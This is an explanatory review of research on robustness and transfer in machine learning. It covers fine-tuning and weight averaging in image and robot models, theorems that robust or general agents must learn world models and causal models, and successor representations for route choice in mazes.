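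Networks trained on the alterations used in the new task transferred much better than networks that weren't, although both groups had done about equally well on their original tasks. On these artificial pictures, the choice of alterations mattered more than almost everything else Speicher and colleagues varied, including the network's design and the number of training pictures, which ranged from 1,000 to 500,000. On the real pictures of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it mattered about as much as the network's design and no more than the number of pictures. Part of the reason may be that adding real photographs also adds variety, as in the scaling runs of Djolonga and colleagues.

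Learning to ignore an alteration on some objects helps with new ones only if the invariance carries over. Speicher and colleagues measured how far a network's features moved when only the alteration changed, as a fraction of the typical distance between the features of two pictures. On objects the networks had not trained on, this fraction was 0.15 for alterations seen in training and 0.39 for others. On CIFAR-10 the gap was smaller, 0.37 against 0.50, so some but not all of the invariance carried over.

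Learning an invariance can also remove information that the next task needs. In another experiment, Speicher and colleagues pasted small objects onto CIFAR-10 pictures at random. They trained one network to classify the pictures without the objects, and another to classify them with the objects present, so that it learned to ignore them. The second network was more robust, labelling 97% of the pictures with pasted objects correctly, compared with 89% for the first. But it transferred worse when the new task was to name the pasted object from ten options. A new last layer on its features reached only 15% accuracy, against 56% for the first network.

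This helps explain why the best strength of adversarial training differed so much between tasks. Salman and colleagues found it was ε = 3 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 1 on CIFAR-100, but about a tenth as large on the other tasks. They illustrate the problem with a task in which a single pixel determines the right answer, with value δ for one class and 0 for the other. An ordinary network can use that pixel however small δ is, but a network trained to ignore changes of size ε should struggle if δ is smaller than ε. Telling two models of aircraft apart may depend on details nearly this fine, unlike telling a ship from a frog.

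To test the idea, they shrank the pictures in all 12 collections to CIFAR's size of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again, which removed the fine detail. The relation between ε and accuracy then looked much the same for every task as for CIFAR. They do not regard this as conclusive, but it fits the view that the value of an invariance depends on whether the new task needs the discarded information. A robot arm trained to ignore the colour of the light should transfer well to most kinds of tidying up, but it will be at a disadvantage in sorting light bulbs into warm and cool.

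### How fine-tuning distorts good features

If transfer goes through shared features, how a network adapts to a new task should affect its robustness afterwards. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) propose a mechanism by which fine-tuning can reduce robustness. They derived it for simple networks and then tested it on real ones.

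For example, suppose the right answer is the sum of two measurements, *x*₁ + *x*₂. Earlier training has given the network a perfect feature, B₁*x*₁ + B₂*x*₂ with B₁ = B₂ = 1, so the last layer only has to multiply it by the right number *v*, which is 1. Every example of the new task has *x*₂ = 0, perhaps because *x*₂ measures yellow light and all the new pictures come from a room with a white lamp.

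Training only the last layer moves *v* from 0 to 1, so the network computes *x*₁ + *x*₂, which is right everywhere, including under a yellow lamp. Fine-tuning the whole network starts from the same values but changes *v* and B₁ together, since raising either one reduces the error. It never changes B₂, because *x*₂ is zero in every example. If the steps are very small, *v*² − B₁² keeps its initial value of −1, and training stops once *v*B₁ = 1. This gives *v* ≈ 0.79 and B₁ ≈ 1.27, so the network now computes *x*₁ + 0.79*x*₂. It still fits the new training data exactly, but under a yellow lamp it underestimates the contribution of *x*₂ by 21%. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. Training has changed the feature in the directions that the new data cover but not in the others, so a single last layer no longer fits both sets of directions.

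"Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution" proves a limit on how well fine-tuning can do on shifted data, for networks with two linear layers. The proof assumes good features from earlier training, a last layer that starts from random or zero weights, and test data that include directions absent from the new training data. Under these conditions, the error on shifted data stays above a fixed bound throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. As the original features get closer to perfect, the error from training only the last layer becomes negligible compared with the error from fine-tuning. If the original features are somewhat wrong, fine-tuning does better on familiar data, because it can correct them there.

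The distortion arises because the last layer starts out far from its correct value, and the features change while it is being corrected. In the numerical example, if *v* is already 1 when fine-tuning of the whole network begins, there is no error to correct and nothing changes. To reduce this distortion, Kumar and colleagues train the last layer first and then fine-tune the whole network. They compared this with the two standard methods on ten shifts, using networks with 50 layers and, for ImageNet, a CLIP model. The shifts included satellite pictures from new continents, unfamiliar breeds of animal, and photographs after training on sketches.

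| Method | Accuracy on familiar data (%) | Accuracy under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Train only the last layer | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Train the last layer, then the whole network | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network scored 2 points higher on familiar data than training only the last layer, but 7 points lower under shift. Part of that 7-point gap comes from an extreme case, the networks trained on sketches, which scored 55.5% on other kinds of picture with fine-tuning and 79.7% with last-layer training. The gap on the other nine shifts averages 5 points. The two-step method matched or beat both alternatives on nearly all the shifts and took about as much computing as ordinary fine-tuning.

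The theory also predicts that fine-tuning should do better when the shift is small or the pretrained features are poor, and the experiments agree. On CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected test set very similar to the original, fine-tuning scored 92.3% and last-layer training 82.7%. With poorer features, from an older training method, fine-tuning again did better under shift, scoring 71% against 66% on an animal recognition task. Where fine-tuning did worse, stopping it early did not make up the difference. Kumar and colleagues deliberately gave fine-tuning an unfair advantage by choosing the stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test itself, but it still reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for last-layer training.

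They also measured the distortion directly. In the animal task, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar pictures by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted pictures by 0.0167. The difference is in the predicted direction but small, whereas in the linear theory features do not move at all in directions the training data does not cover. A real network evidently spreads its changes much more evenly than the theory implies. Training the last layer first had a much clearer effect, reducing the movement to about 0.001 for both kinds of picture.

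### Averaging old and new weights

Models like CLIP can label pictures without any training on the new task. CLIP compares a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and picks the closest match, and the captions in effect supply a ready-made last layer. This makes it possible to measure what fine-tuning costs compared with no fine-tuning at all. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, did this with ImageNet and five shifted versions, and proposed a very simple repair. They fine-tune the model, then average its weights with the original ones:

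θ = (1 − α)·θ₀ + α·θ₁

Here θ₀ are the weights before fine-tuning, θ₁ are the weights after it, and α is between 0 and 1. They recommend α = 0.5 unless there is a reason to choose another value.

| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | Average of five shifts (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 76.6 | 73.4 | 77.7 |
| New last layer only | 85.2 | 72.6 | 76.1 |
| Whole network fine-tuned | 86.2 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
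| Average of the first and third, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 | 79.9 |

Fine-tuning the whole network raised accuracy on ImageNet by almost 10 points and lowered it under shift by almost 5 points. The averaged model did better than both of the models it was made from, on ImageNet and on the shifted tests. A bad starting point for the last layer, the explanation given by Kumar and colleagues, is unlikely to be the only reason fine-tuning reduces robustness, because this network began fine-tuning with a sensible last layer, built from captions, and still became less robust.

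Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights works here because the fine-tuned model started from the original one, and accuracy stays high along the straight line between the two sets of weights. Researchers don't fully understand why it stays high. If two networks start from different random weights, their average usually does no better than guessing.

Weight averaging is easier to analyse when fine-tuning changes only the last layer, because averaging the weights then amounts to averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the fine-tuned model gives "dog" a score of 3 and "cat" 2.5, while the original gives "cat" 6 and "dog" 2. The averages are 4.25 for "cat" and 2.5 for "dog", so the averaged model chooses "cat", as the original did, because the original's preference was stronger. Wortsman and colleagues found that the original model tended to have the wider margin between its top two scores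 on shifted pictures, and the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. When the two disagree, the averaged model therefore tends to match whichever is better in those conditions.

They also showed that the damage from fine-tuning is hard to notice. Two learning rates, which set the size of each training step, gave models that differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted data. A developer who tested only on familiar data could not have told which model handled the shift better. Averaging removed most of this sensitivity to the learning rate.

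On six distribution shifts outside ImageNet, averaging the original and fine-tuned weights improved accuracy by 1.7 to 23.2 points over the fine-tuned model and lowered it by at most 0.3 points on familiar data. The six included satellite and wildlife pictures on which the original model scored below 30%, so its weights helped even where it performed poorly. Averaging also raised accuracy on seven fine-tuning tasks by 0.6 to 2.8 points. It therefore improved both the transferred skill and its robustness, with no extra computation.

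All of these tests concerned image classification. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) applies the same formula to language models trained to solve math problems. Models early in fine-tuning produced more varied attempts, later ones more often got the first attempt right, and the averaged model combined both strengths. Further training by trial and error also reached higher first-attempt accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. These experiments did not test robustness, but varied attempts may be useful when the usual solution fails.

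### Adapting robots to new tasks

Pretrained robot policies often can't do a new task at all, so there may be little skill to preserve by averaging. The question is then what remains of the general features after a robot has learned the task from very little data. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026) gave the policy π0.5 a single demonstration of each of ten long simulated tasks, such as putting two moka pots on a stove. Without the demonstration, it succeeded in 0% of attempts.

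Their method has two stages. First, the policy fine-tunes on the demonstration by imitation, which raised its average success rate to 33.5%. It usually approached the right objects in the right order but fumbled the grasps. Then they freeze the policy and train a small additional network by trial and error, where the only feedback is whether the task is complete. The frozen policy proposes an action, and the small network can replace it with a better one. This raised the average success rate to 91.2%. On two real tasks with a two-armed robot, the success rate rose from 33.5% to 73.5%, in 15 attempts per task.

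The small network failed to learn the tasks when it had to learn its own visual features from scratch. It did learn them with frozen features from a model trained on ordinary pictures, but it needed considerably more practice than with features from the robot policy itself. Features from the original policy and from the versions fine-tuned on one demonstration and on 50 worked about equally well on two of three tasks, so fine-tuning had added little to them.

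Some robustness carried over with the features. When Kowshik and colleagues changed the colours and textures of the objects or reworded the instructions, both the adapted policy and the policy before practice kept most of their success rates. They attribute this to the frozen part, since the small network adds little ability to see or understand language. One would expect this if features that tolerate changes in appearance serve both old and new tasks.

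When Kowshik and colleagues swapped the starting positions of two objects in five of the tasks, the adapted policy's success rate fell from 88.7% to 0%. The policy that had only seen the demonstration fell from 38.9% to 0%. Practice had therefore added about 50 points on familiar layouts and nothing on the swapped ones. The features may well have distinguished a moka pot from a pan wherever each stood, but the part of the system that turns features into movement had only practised around one arrangement.

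The results were more mixed when an object had a new shape. The average success rate across four tasks fell from 92.5% to 29.0%. Most of the remaining successes came from putting a bowl into a drawer, where the rate fell only from 98.7% to 90.7% because the old grasp still fitted the new bowl. The rate was 20.7% in the task with a mug and a microwave, and below 3% in the other two. As the distinction by Gao and colleagues between visual and behavioural changes would suggest, a robot can be robust to a change that leaves the required movement the same but fail when the movement has to change.

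Kowshik and colleagues gradually widened the range of starting positions during trial and error, without adding demonstrations. For displacements of up to 20 cm, the resulting policy recovered most of the performance of a policy trained on 50 demonstrations. They found no such remedy for changes that require a new way of grasping.

Fine-tuning can also damage skills unrelated to the new task. In *HOST*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three robot policies on 50 demonstrations of each new task, then retested them on seven tasks they had already mastered. One policy kept 43% of its earlier success rate, another 22% and π0.5 only 20%. The old tasks and their conditions had not changed, so the drop was not a failure of transfer or of robustness to new surroundings. The new training had overwritten weights that the old skills shared. Including some demonstrations of the old tasks would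 probably have preserved more of those skills.

HOST, the alternative that Chen and colleagues propose, leaves all the weights unchanged. A person records one video of the new task, and the policy uses it as a guide while it works. The policy estimates how far the robot has got in the task, predicts what the robot's cameras should see as the task continues, and then derives the movements that would produce those views. It learned to do this from 5,847 videos of people and 193,462 recordings of robots performing 229 tasks.

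On new tasks, HOST succeeded in 62% of attempts, compared with 56% for the best fine-tuned policy. It could use a new skill after about 29 seconds, the time needed to record the video, while fine-tuning took four hours or more of collecting demonstrations and training. HOST's success on the old tasks stayed the same apart from ordinary variation between trials, as expected with unchanged weights. Freezing the weights was not enough alone, since a version that received the whole video without tracking its progress through it succeeded in only 21% of attempts.

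Chen and colleagues also tested HOST under changed conditions during the new tasks. Its success rate fell by 1 percentage point under different lighting, 4 with substituted objects, 6 in a different scene, and 9 when a person moved an object while the robot was working, which is a runtime obstacle. The last drop may not have been larger because the robot estimates its progress afresh, so it can work out which stage of the task it is at after a disturbance. Only HOST was tested this way, so the results do not show whether a fine-tuned policy would have lost more. Several of the researchers also worked at the robot company X Square Robot, all the experiments used one model of two-armed robot, and people judged whether each attempt succeeded.

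## What each ability requires an agent to know

The robot policy of Kowshik and colleagues failed once two objects had swapped places. It could not work out which movements would finish the task from the new arrangement. A world model, which is knowledge that predicts the result of each action in each state, might have let it do so. A causal model is a world model that also specifies which variables influence which, and so what happens when something forces one of them to change.

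Researchers disagree about whether agents need such knowledge. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent can behave intelligently by reacting to what it perceives, without an explicit representation of its surroundings. A 1970 theorem by Conant and Ashby is often taken to prove the opposite, that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* that the theorem proves only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, and that this function could be trivial, such as doing the same thing in every state.

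Richens, Everitt and others at Google DeepMind have since proved two stronger results, one about adapting to changed conditions and one about reaching new goals. In both proofs, an observer gives the agent many problems and calculates from its choices alone how the environment must work.

### What reaching new goals requires

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states. Taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′* with some probability P, and a world model estimates every such P with limited error. They assume that the agent sees the whole state, has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change.

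The simplest goal in this setting is a state to reach or an action to take, immediately, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also be a chain of sub-goals that the agent must complete in order, or a choice between such chains. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain.

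For every goal of depth up to *n*, an agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate. If the best agent would repair the machine or find the engineer half the time, an agent with δ = 0.04 must do so at least 48% of the time.

The proof gives the agent a choice between two ways to reach its goal. Suppose a robot arm's grasp of a slippery mug holds with probability P. The arm can press a green button and then succeed at most *r* times in ten tries, or press a red button and then succeed more than *r* times in ten. Every try must use the same grasp, so the arm can't fail on purpose. It can also always return to the mug for another try, so the better button depends only on P and *r*.

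If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six successes is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. A competent arm therefore presses red for every *r* up to 6 and green from 7 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates P as 7/10. Any P between about 0.65 and 0.74 would produce the same switch, but more tries narrow that range. An imperfect arm may press the worse button when the two chances are nearly equal, which makes the switching point less clear.

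With N tries, the switch lies within √(N·P(1 − P)/(1 − δ)) of the expected number of successes, N·P. Each try takes two sub-goals, getting back to the mug to grasp it and then the outcome, and the button takes one, so the depth is *n* = 2N + 1. Dividing by N and substituting gives the bound in the theorem, where P̂ is the observer's estimate:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, the largest possible errors are as follows.

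| Failure rate δ | Depth 51 | Depth 201 | Depth 2,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

Quadrupling the depth of the goals halves the error in the agent's model. Depth matters more than the success rate. For example, an agent that achieves goals of depth 2,001 at only a tenth of the best possible success rate must have as good a model as one that nearly matches the best possible rate at depth 201.

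The bound is loose for rare events. With P = 0.01, δ = 0.04 and *n* = 201, the error can reach 0.0102, which is more than P, so the agent could act as if the event never happens. This matters for robustness because a robust arm often has to deal with rare slips and jams.

An agent that pursues only immediate outcomes does not need a world model in this sense. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract even partial information about the probabilities from the choices of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action. Such an agent has to know which grasp is most likely to hold, but not how likely that is.

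The theorem assumes competence at every goal up to depth *n*, which no real agent has. To test how much this matters, Richens and colleagues used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained an agent on sequences of random actions, and it became more competent with longer sequences. However long it trained, it still failed completely at some goals compared with the best agent, so the theorem's guarantee was empty for it. A simplified version of the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank in proportion to 1/√n as the agent learned to handle deeper goals.

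The proof uses artificial goals, such as grasping a mug at most seven times out of ten. A sceptic could object that a household robot might handle these badly and still do every useful chore well. Richens and colleagues reply that the proof needs only about *n* such goals, not every goal of that depth, and that many other sets of simple tasks would probably work too. But they haven't shown that ordinary chores are one of those sets.

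Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A table listing the right first action for every dilemma would encode the probabilities too, although nothing in it would look like a model. They conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents. This is true of the information an agent must acquire, but it leaves open how engineers should build the agent.

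### What adapting to changed conditions requires

The earlier theorem, by Richens and Everitt, concerns an agent that makes a decision on the same task under many distribution shifts. They treat a shift as an intervention, in which something outside the system forces a variable to change. The agent's regret is how much less utility it gets than the best possible agent would, where utility is a number for how good the outcome is.

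Suppose a kitchen has a lever on the wall and a valve in a pipe. The lever is up half the time, and the valve is open half the time. 90% of the time, either the lever is up and the valve is open, or the lever is down and the valve is shut. The lever may control the valve through a linkage that sometimes sticks, or it may be only a gauge that the valve moves. Either explanation could produce these frequencies.

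The two causal models make different predictions when someone sets X directly. If X causes Y, setting X to 1 makes Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9. If Y causes X, setting X only stops it from indicating the value of Y, which is still 1 with probability 0.5.

Now suppose a robot arm must decide whether to put a bucket under the pipe. It loses 3 points for a flood without a bucket and 1 point for an unnecessary bucket, so it should place the bucket when the probability that the valve is open is above 0.25. The arm can't see the lever or the valve, but it receives a description of what someone has done to them.

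| What someone does | Chance the valve is open if X causes Y | Best choice | Chance the valve is open if Y causes X | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | Bucket | 0.5 | Bucket |
| Forces the lever up | 0.9 | Bucket | 0.5 | Bucket |
| Forces the lever down | 0.1 | No bucket | 0.5 | Bucket |

No single choice is right in both kitchens when someone forces the lever down. If the lever controls the valve, placing the bucket loses 0.6 points more than necessary on average, and if the lever is a gauge, leaving the bucket out loses 1 point more than necessary. To have low regret in both kitchens, an arm must therefore make choices that depend on the direction of cause and effect.

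Forcing the lever up does not reveal the causal direction, because the bucket is the best choice either way. Richens and Everitt get information from such cases by mixing two interventions at random and finding where the agent's choice flips. Suppose someone forces the lever up with probability *q* and otherwise forces the valve shut. If *p* is the chance that forcing the lever up leaves the valve open, water flows with probability *q* × *p*, and the bucket becomes worthwhile at *q* = 0.25/*p*. The arm's choice should flip at *q* = 0.28 if the lever controls the valve and at *q* = 0.50 if it is a gauge. An observer who knows the costs can calculate *p* from the value of *q* at which the choice flips.

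An arm that isn't quite optimal may flip a little early or late. If its regret is always at most 0.1 points, a flip at *q* = 0.28 implies that *p* is between about 0.81 and 0.99, which still rules out 0.5. Halving that limit on regret would halve the range.

Once the observer knows how the valve responds to everything else, they can use the same method to learn how the lever responds to whatever influences it, and then continue upstream. In the proof, the observer finds what directly influences a variable by setting every other variable to a chosen value, changing them one at a time, and checking whether the first variable's probabilities change.

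In the theorem's general form, the agent faces every shift that changes variables in ways that don't depend on other variables' values, such as setting a variable, moving it by a fixed amount or flipping it. It also faces random mixtures of these shifts. If the agent's regret is at most δ under all of them, its choices determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects its utility. The model is exact when regret is zero. For small δ, the errors in the model's probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links.

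This holds for almost all decision tasks. The exceptions are finely balanced tasks, such as those where a variable changes how much the outcome varies but not its average. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find low-regret choices under any shift the agent is told about. In tests on 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables each, they recovered the causal links from the agents' choices.

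The theorem excludes tasks in which one policy is best under all conditions. Suppose the arm has to shelve a mug and the only shift is a new yellow lamp. The best movement doesn't change, so the arm can succeed by ignoring the colour of the light, just as the networks in the previous section learned to ignore a rotation or a blur. That kind of robustness needs no causal model. The requirement applies when the shifts change the best action. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to a smaller set of shifts will have learned less of the causal structure.

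### Why adapting takes more knowledge

Richens and colleagues conclude from the two theorems together that adapting to changed environments requires strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals. Their argument concerns variables that change together within a single time step, as the lever and the valve may.

Suppose a second robot arm can see the lever and the valve and has learned, for each of its actions, how likely each combination of positions is at the next step. These probabilities are the same whether the lever moves the valve or the valve moves the lever. The arm can therefore plan perfectly for any goal in its normal kitchen, such as waiting until the valve is open and then filling a pan, without knowing which controls the other. But when a visitor forces the lever down, the arm can't predict whether the valve will move, so it has no basis for deciding whether to fetch a bucket.

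The difference disappears when the agent can carry out the intervention itself. If the arm can pull the lever, its world model must already include what the valve is likely to do afterwards. The extra knowledge therefore concerns changes the agent cannot make, such as a wet floor, a stuck drawer or another person's interference. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities in a world model carry some causal information, and leave open how much causal knowledge an agent needs to reach new goals.

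In the other direction, robustness can supply the knowledge needed for new goals. Richens and Everitt show that an agent's optimal choices on just one task, under all the shifts, contain enough information to work out the optimal choice for other objectives over the same variables. If the bucket arm copes with every change to the lever and the valve, its choices contain the information needed for the new task of shutting off a pump whenever the valve closes. But they need not contain information about variables that don't affect the bucket task, such as the state of a dishwasher that has no bearing on floods. The agent may also be unable to use the information in its choices.

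Behaviour could reveal the same asymmetry if experimenters moved the goal for some animals or machines and blocked the path for others.

The need for causal knowledge also limits what training data can achieve. In a typical classification problem, the label may cause the features, as a disease causes symptoms, or the reverse. Richens and Everitt note that a learner can use a large sample from one set of conditions to estimate how often features and labels occur together but, without further assumptions, not to determine which causes which. A learner that must cope with changes to either one therefore has to solve a causal discovery problem as well as a classification problem. Even unlabelled examples from changed conditions can help. If someone changes how often the valve opens, and the lever's position then changes too, the valve evidently influences the lever. This is one reason why varied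 training could help in ways that more training of the same kind does not, as Miller and colleagues conjectured for photographs from varied viewpoints.

Knowing the direction of cause and effect may also speed up relearning. If the lever controls the valve and the household starts leaving it up 90% of the time, a learner with the causal model needs to change only the probability that the lever is up. A learner who models the same data backwards, from valve to lever, has to change three probabilities: the chance that the valve is open rises from 0.5 to 0.82, the chance that the lever is up when the valve is open from 0.9 to 0.99, and the chance that it is up when the valve is shut from 0.1 to 0.5. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (Le Priol, Babanezhad Harikandeh and colleagues, 2020) found that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when, as here, the intervention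 is on the cause.

### Shifts that nobody announces

Richens and Everitt's agent always knows what has changed. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on the patients, so has to use knowledge of diseases, symptoms and side effects to work out how the treatment has altered them.

The theorem still implies that an agent that copes with unannounced shifts must have learned the causal model, because it could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement. A causal model is enough to choose well when a shift is announced, but not when it is unannounced, because the agent then also has to find out what happened.

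The theorem applies even less to obstacles that appear during a task, because in its setting the agent makes one decision after the shift is already in place. It also doesn't cover shifts that introduce a new variable. A cereal box that slides into the arm's path counts as an intervention only if the causal model already has a variable for the box's position.

The proof also excludes cases in which the agent's action changes the part of the environment that determines its utility. This rules out almost everything a robot does, including moving a mug to a shelf. Richens and Everitt thought the restriction mainly simplified the mathematics, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) confirmed that the result holds without it. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* proves that agents able to adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model even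 when their actions affect the environment. Its example is an industrial robot that uses tools, moves about and transforms products. The paper also applies the results to sequences of decisions in which the agent sees only part of the state. This makes the result more comparable to the 2025 theorem, which also concerns agents that act on their surroundings. The new proof relies on knowing the optimal policy under each shift, so it too concerns agents much better than real ones.

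*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) examines how an agent can find out what has changed. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard model of planning when the agent can't see the full state. The agent keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. Ceriscioli and Mohan extend the belief to give a probability for each combination of state and possible shift. Their example is a delivery rover that learned to drive in a city with mild weather and then has to work somewhere with different friction or visibility.

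A robot arm might expect its grasp of a mug's handle to hold 90% of the time if the handle is clean and 30% of the time if it is greasy. It starts by giving each possibility a probability of 0.5. A slip is seven times as likely with grease as without, so the probability of grease rises to 0.875 after one slip and 0.98 after two.

The arm then uses this belief to choose an action. If a successful lift is worth 10 points, grasping the handle is worth 9 points on average without grease and 3 with it. Scooping the mug up from below succeeds 60% of the time in either case, so it is worth 6. If *b* is the probability of grease, grasping the handle is worth 9 − 6*b*, so the arm should scoop when *b* is above 0.5. Plotted against *b*, the value of each plan is a straight line, and the value of choosing the best plan is the height of the highest line at each *b*.

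Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that this shape, made of straight pieces and bending only upwards, still holds when the shift is unknown and the agent plans any fixed number of steps ahead. Standard planning methods for POMDPs rely on this shape to store a limited set of lines instead of a value for every possible belief. The same calculation can assign a value to an action that helps identify the shift, such as a test grasp.

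Some shifts are impossible to tell apart because they produce the same observed frequencies. A fair coin might come up heads 75% of the time because someone turns over half the tails, or all the tails and half the heads. The theory also assumes that the agent already has the causal model and a set of candidate shifts, so the agent can't recognise a change outside that set. The paper has no experiments. The belief can also become very large, since 1,000 states and 50 candidate shifts give 50,000 combinations.

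Ceriscioli and Mohan's update rule assumes that the shift stays the same throughout the task. If the mug's handle is clean for ten grasps and all ten hold, the odds of grease fall from even to about 1 in 59,000. If someone then spills oil on it, the arm has to slip six times in a row before grease becomes the more likely explanation. The method therefore suits static shifts better than obstacles that appear during the task. An arm that allowed for a change at any moment would respond sooner, but it would have to track more possibilities.

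### Models that hold only in places

The 2025 theorem has also drawn criticism for assuming an agent that is competent at all goals of a given depth. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that if a non-optimal agent chooses each action from the current state and the goal alone, it cannot keep its failure rate below any fixed level as goals get deeper. For example, if an arm's chance of succeeding at one step is 98% of the best possible, its chance of completing 35 such steps in a row is only 49% of the best possible.

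Richens and colleagues point out that for any failure rate below 1, a large enough depth makes the recovered model as accurate as one likes. That result doesn't apply to a less than perfect agent of this kind, because no single failure rate below 1 holds for it at every depth. A single overall failure rate also gives too much weight to an agent's worst weaknesses, which may be irrelevant to most of what it does. Lu and colleagues give the example of web tasks, which often depend on one crucial step, such as logging in or submitting a form.

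They propose to certify one transition at a time, where a transition is a particular action in a particular state leading to a particular next state. They construct goals for which the best possible chance of success depends only on that transition's probability, much like the mug and the two buttons, and check whether the agent's choices are consistent with a failure rate of at most δ on them. If they are, the error in the estimated probability is at most

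(1/(1 − 2δ)) · [ 1/(2(n + 1)) + δ·P(1 − P) ]

for any δ below 0.5. The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the 1/√n in the bound of Richens and colleagues. At *n* = 100, Lu and colleagues report an error limit of 0.67% for their method and 5.31% for the older bound.

That comparison probably overstates the gap, because their algorithm appears to count repetitions of the transition, whereas Richens and colleagues count sub-goals, two for each repetition. With 100 repetitions in both, the 5.31% would be about 3.7%. The second term also doesn't shrink with depth, so the advantage depends on a small failure rate. For P = 0.5, δ = 0.2 and 100 repetitions, the new limit is 0.09 and the older one is 0.06.

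Certification also requires the true probability, or a good estimate of it, from a simulator or recorded data. Some outside check is necessary because Lu and colleagues show that one can construct a false model of the environment in which an agent's behaviour looks competent even where it performs badly. The agent's choices alone therefore can't show whether it has a poor model or plans poorly with a good one.

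In a simulated environment with 20 states, the error on certified transitions fell as the goals became deeper, but the error on uncertified ones stayed high. Lu and colleagues then built a maze with 625 states, placing a key and a door at certified transitions and a pen and paper at uncertified ones. The agent fetched the key and reached the door by a nearly optimal route, but it often got stuck in loops on the way to the pen and paper. This is not very surprising, because the experimenters used the true probabilities to place the objects, while the agent had learned from a limited number of random walks that left parts of the maze unvisited.

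Still, an agent could be good at reaching new goals in the maze but bad at getting around obstacles, because it can reach many new goals through the same few well-known corridors. If something blocks one of those corridors, the agent has to go through parts of the maze that its earlier goals never required it to know.

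## New goals and blocked paths

After a rat has learned the way to food in a maze, the food may move to another room, and the rat must then transfer what it knows about the maze to a new goal. A passage may also close while the food stays where it was, in which case the rat needs robustness to find another way there. How well it copes with either change depends on what it stored while learning. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards, have studied three ways of choosing a route that differ in what the agent stores.

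### Three ways to choose a route

Suppose a maze has two entrances, rooms 1 and 2. Room 1 leads through room 3 to room 5, which holds a reward of 10. Room 2 leads through room 4 to room 6, which holds a reward of 1. The agent multiplies a reward by a discount γ = 0.9 for each step needed to reach it. Each reward is two steps from its entrance, so entering room 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 10 = 8.1, and entering room 2 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.81.

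An agent with stored action values learns these two results by trial and error and can look them up instantly, but it keeps no record of where the rewards were or which doors led to them. Researchers call this model-free learning and associate it with habits.

A planning agent stores a map of which room leads to which and the reward in each room. Each time it has to choose, it recalculates 8.1 and 0.81 by tracing the routes on the map. This takes more computation as mazes grow. Ten junctions with three exits each allow 59,049 routes, although a good search method can skip most of them.

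The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, lies in between. For each room, the agent stores a prediction of how often it will visit every other room from there, with later visits counting for less. These predictions form a table M, with one row for each starting room. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each room to each other room under the agent's present habits, then

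M = I + γT + γ²T² + …

where I counts the visit to the starting room itself. The agent keeps the current rewards in a separate list R. The value of every room is then

V = MR

*Reward Bases* (2024) shows that this is the ordinary definition of value, V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …, with the rewards factored out. In the example, the row for room 1 contains 1 for room 1, 0.9 for room 3 and 0.81 for room 5. Multiplying 0.81 by the reward of 10 gives 8.1, as before.

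Now someone swaps the rewards, and the agent learns this by visiting rooms 5 and 6. Its predictions of where each entrance leads are still correct. With the new list R, room 1 is worth 0.81 and room 2 is worth 8.1, so the agent switches to room 2 without having gone through either entrance since the change. The agent with stored action values keeps choosing room 1.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay in place and someone swaps the doors, so that room 3 leads to room 6 and room 4 to room 5. The agent discovers this by starting from rooms 3 and 4. It corrects its predictions for those two rooms and now values them at 0.9 and 9. But the row for room 1 still contains 0.81 for room 5, so the agent still values room 1 at 8.1 and room 2 at 0.81, although the true values are now reversed. The planner changes two links on its map and makes the right choice.

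| Agent | Choice after the rewards swap | Choice after the doors swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored action values | Room 1 (wrong) | Room 1 (wrong) |
| Successor representation | Room 2 (right) | Room 1 (wrong) |
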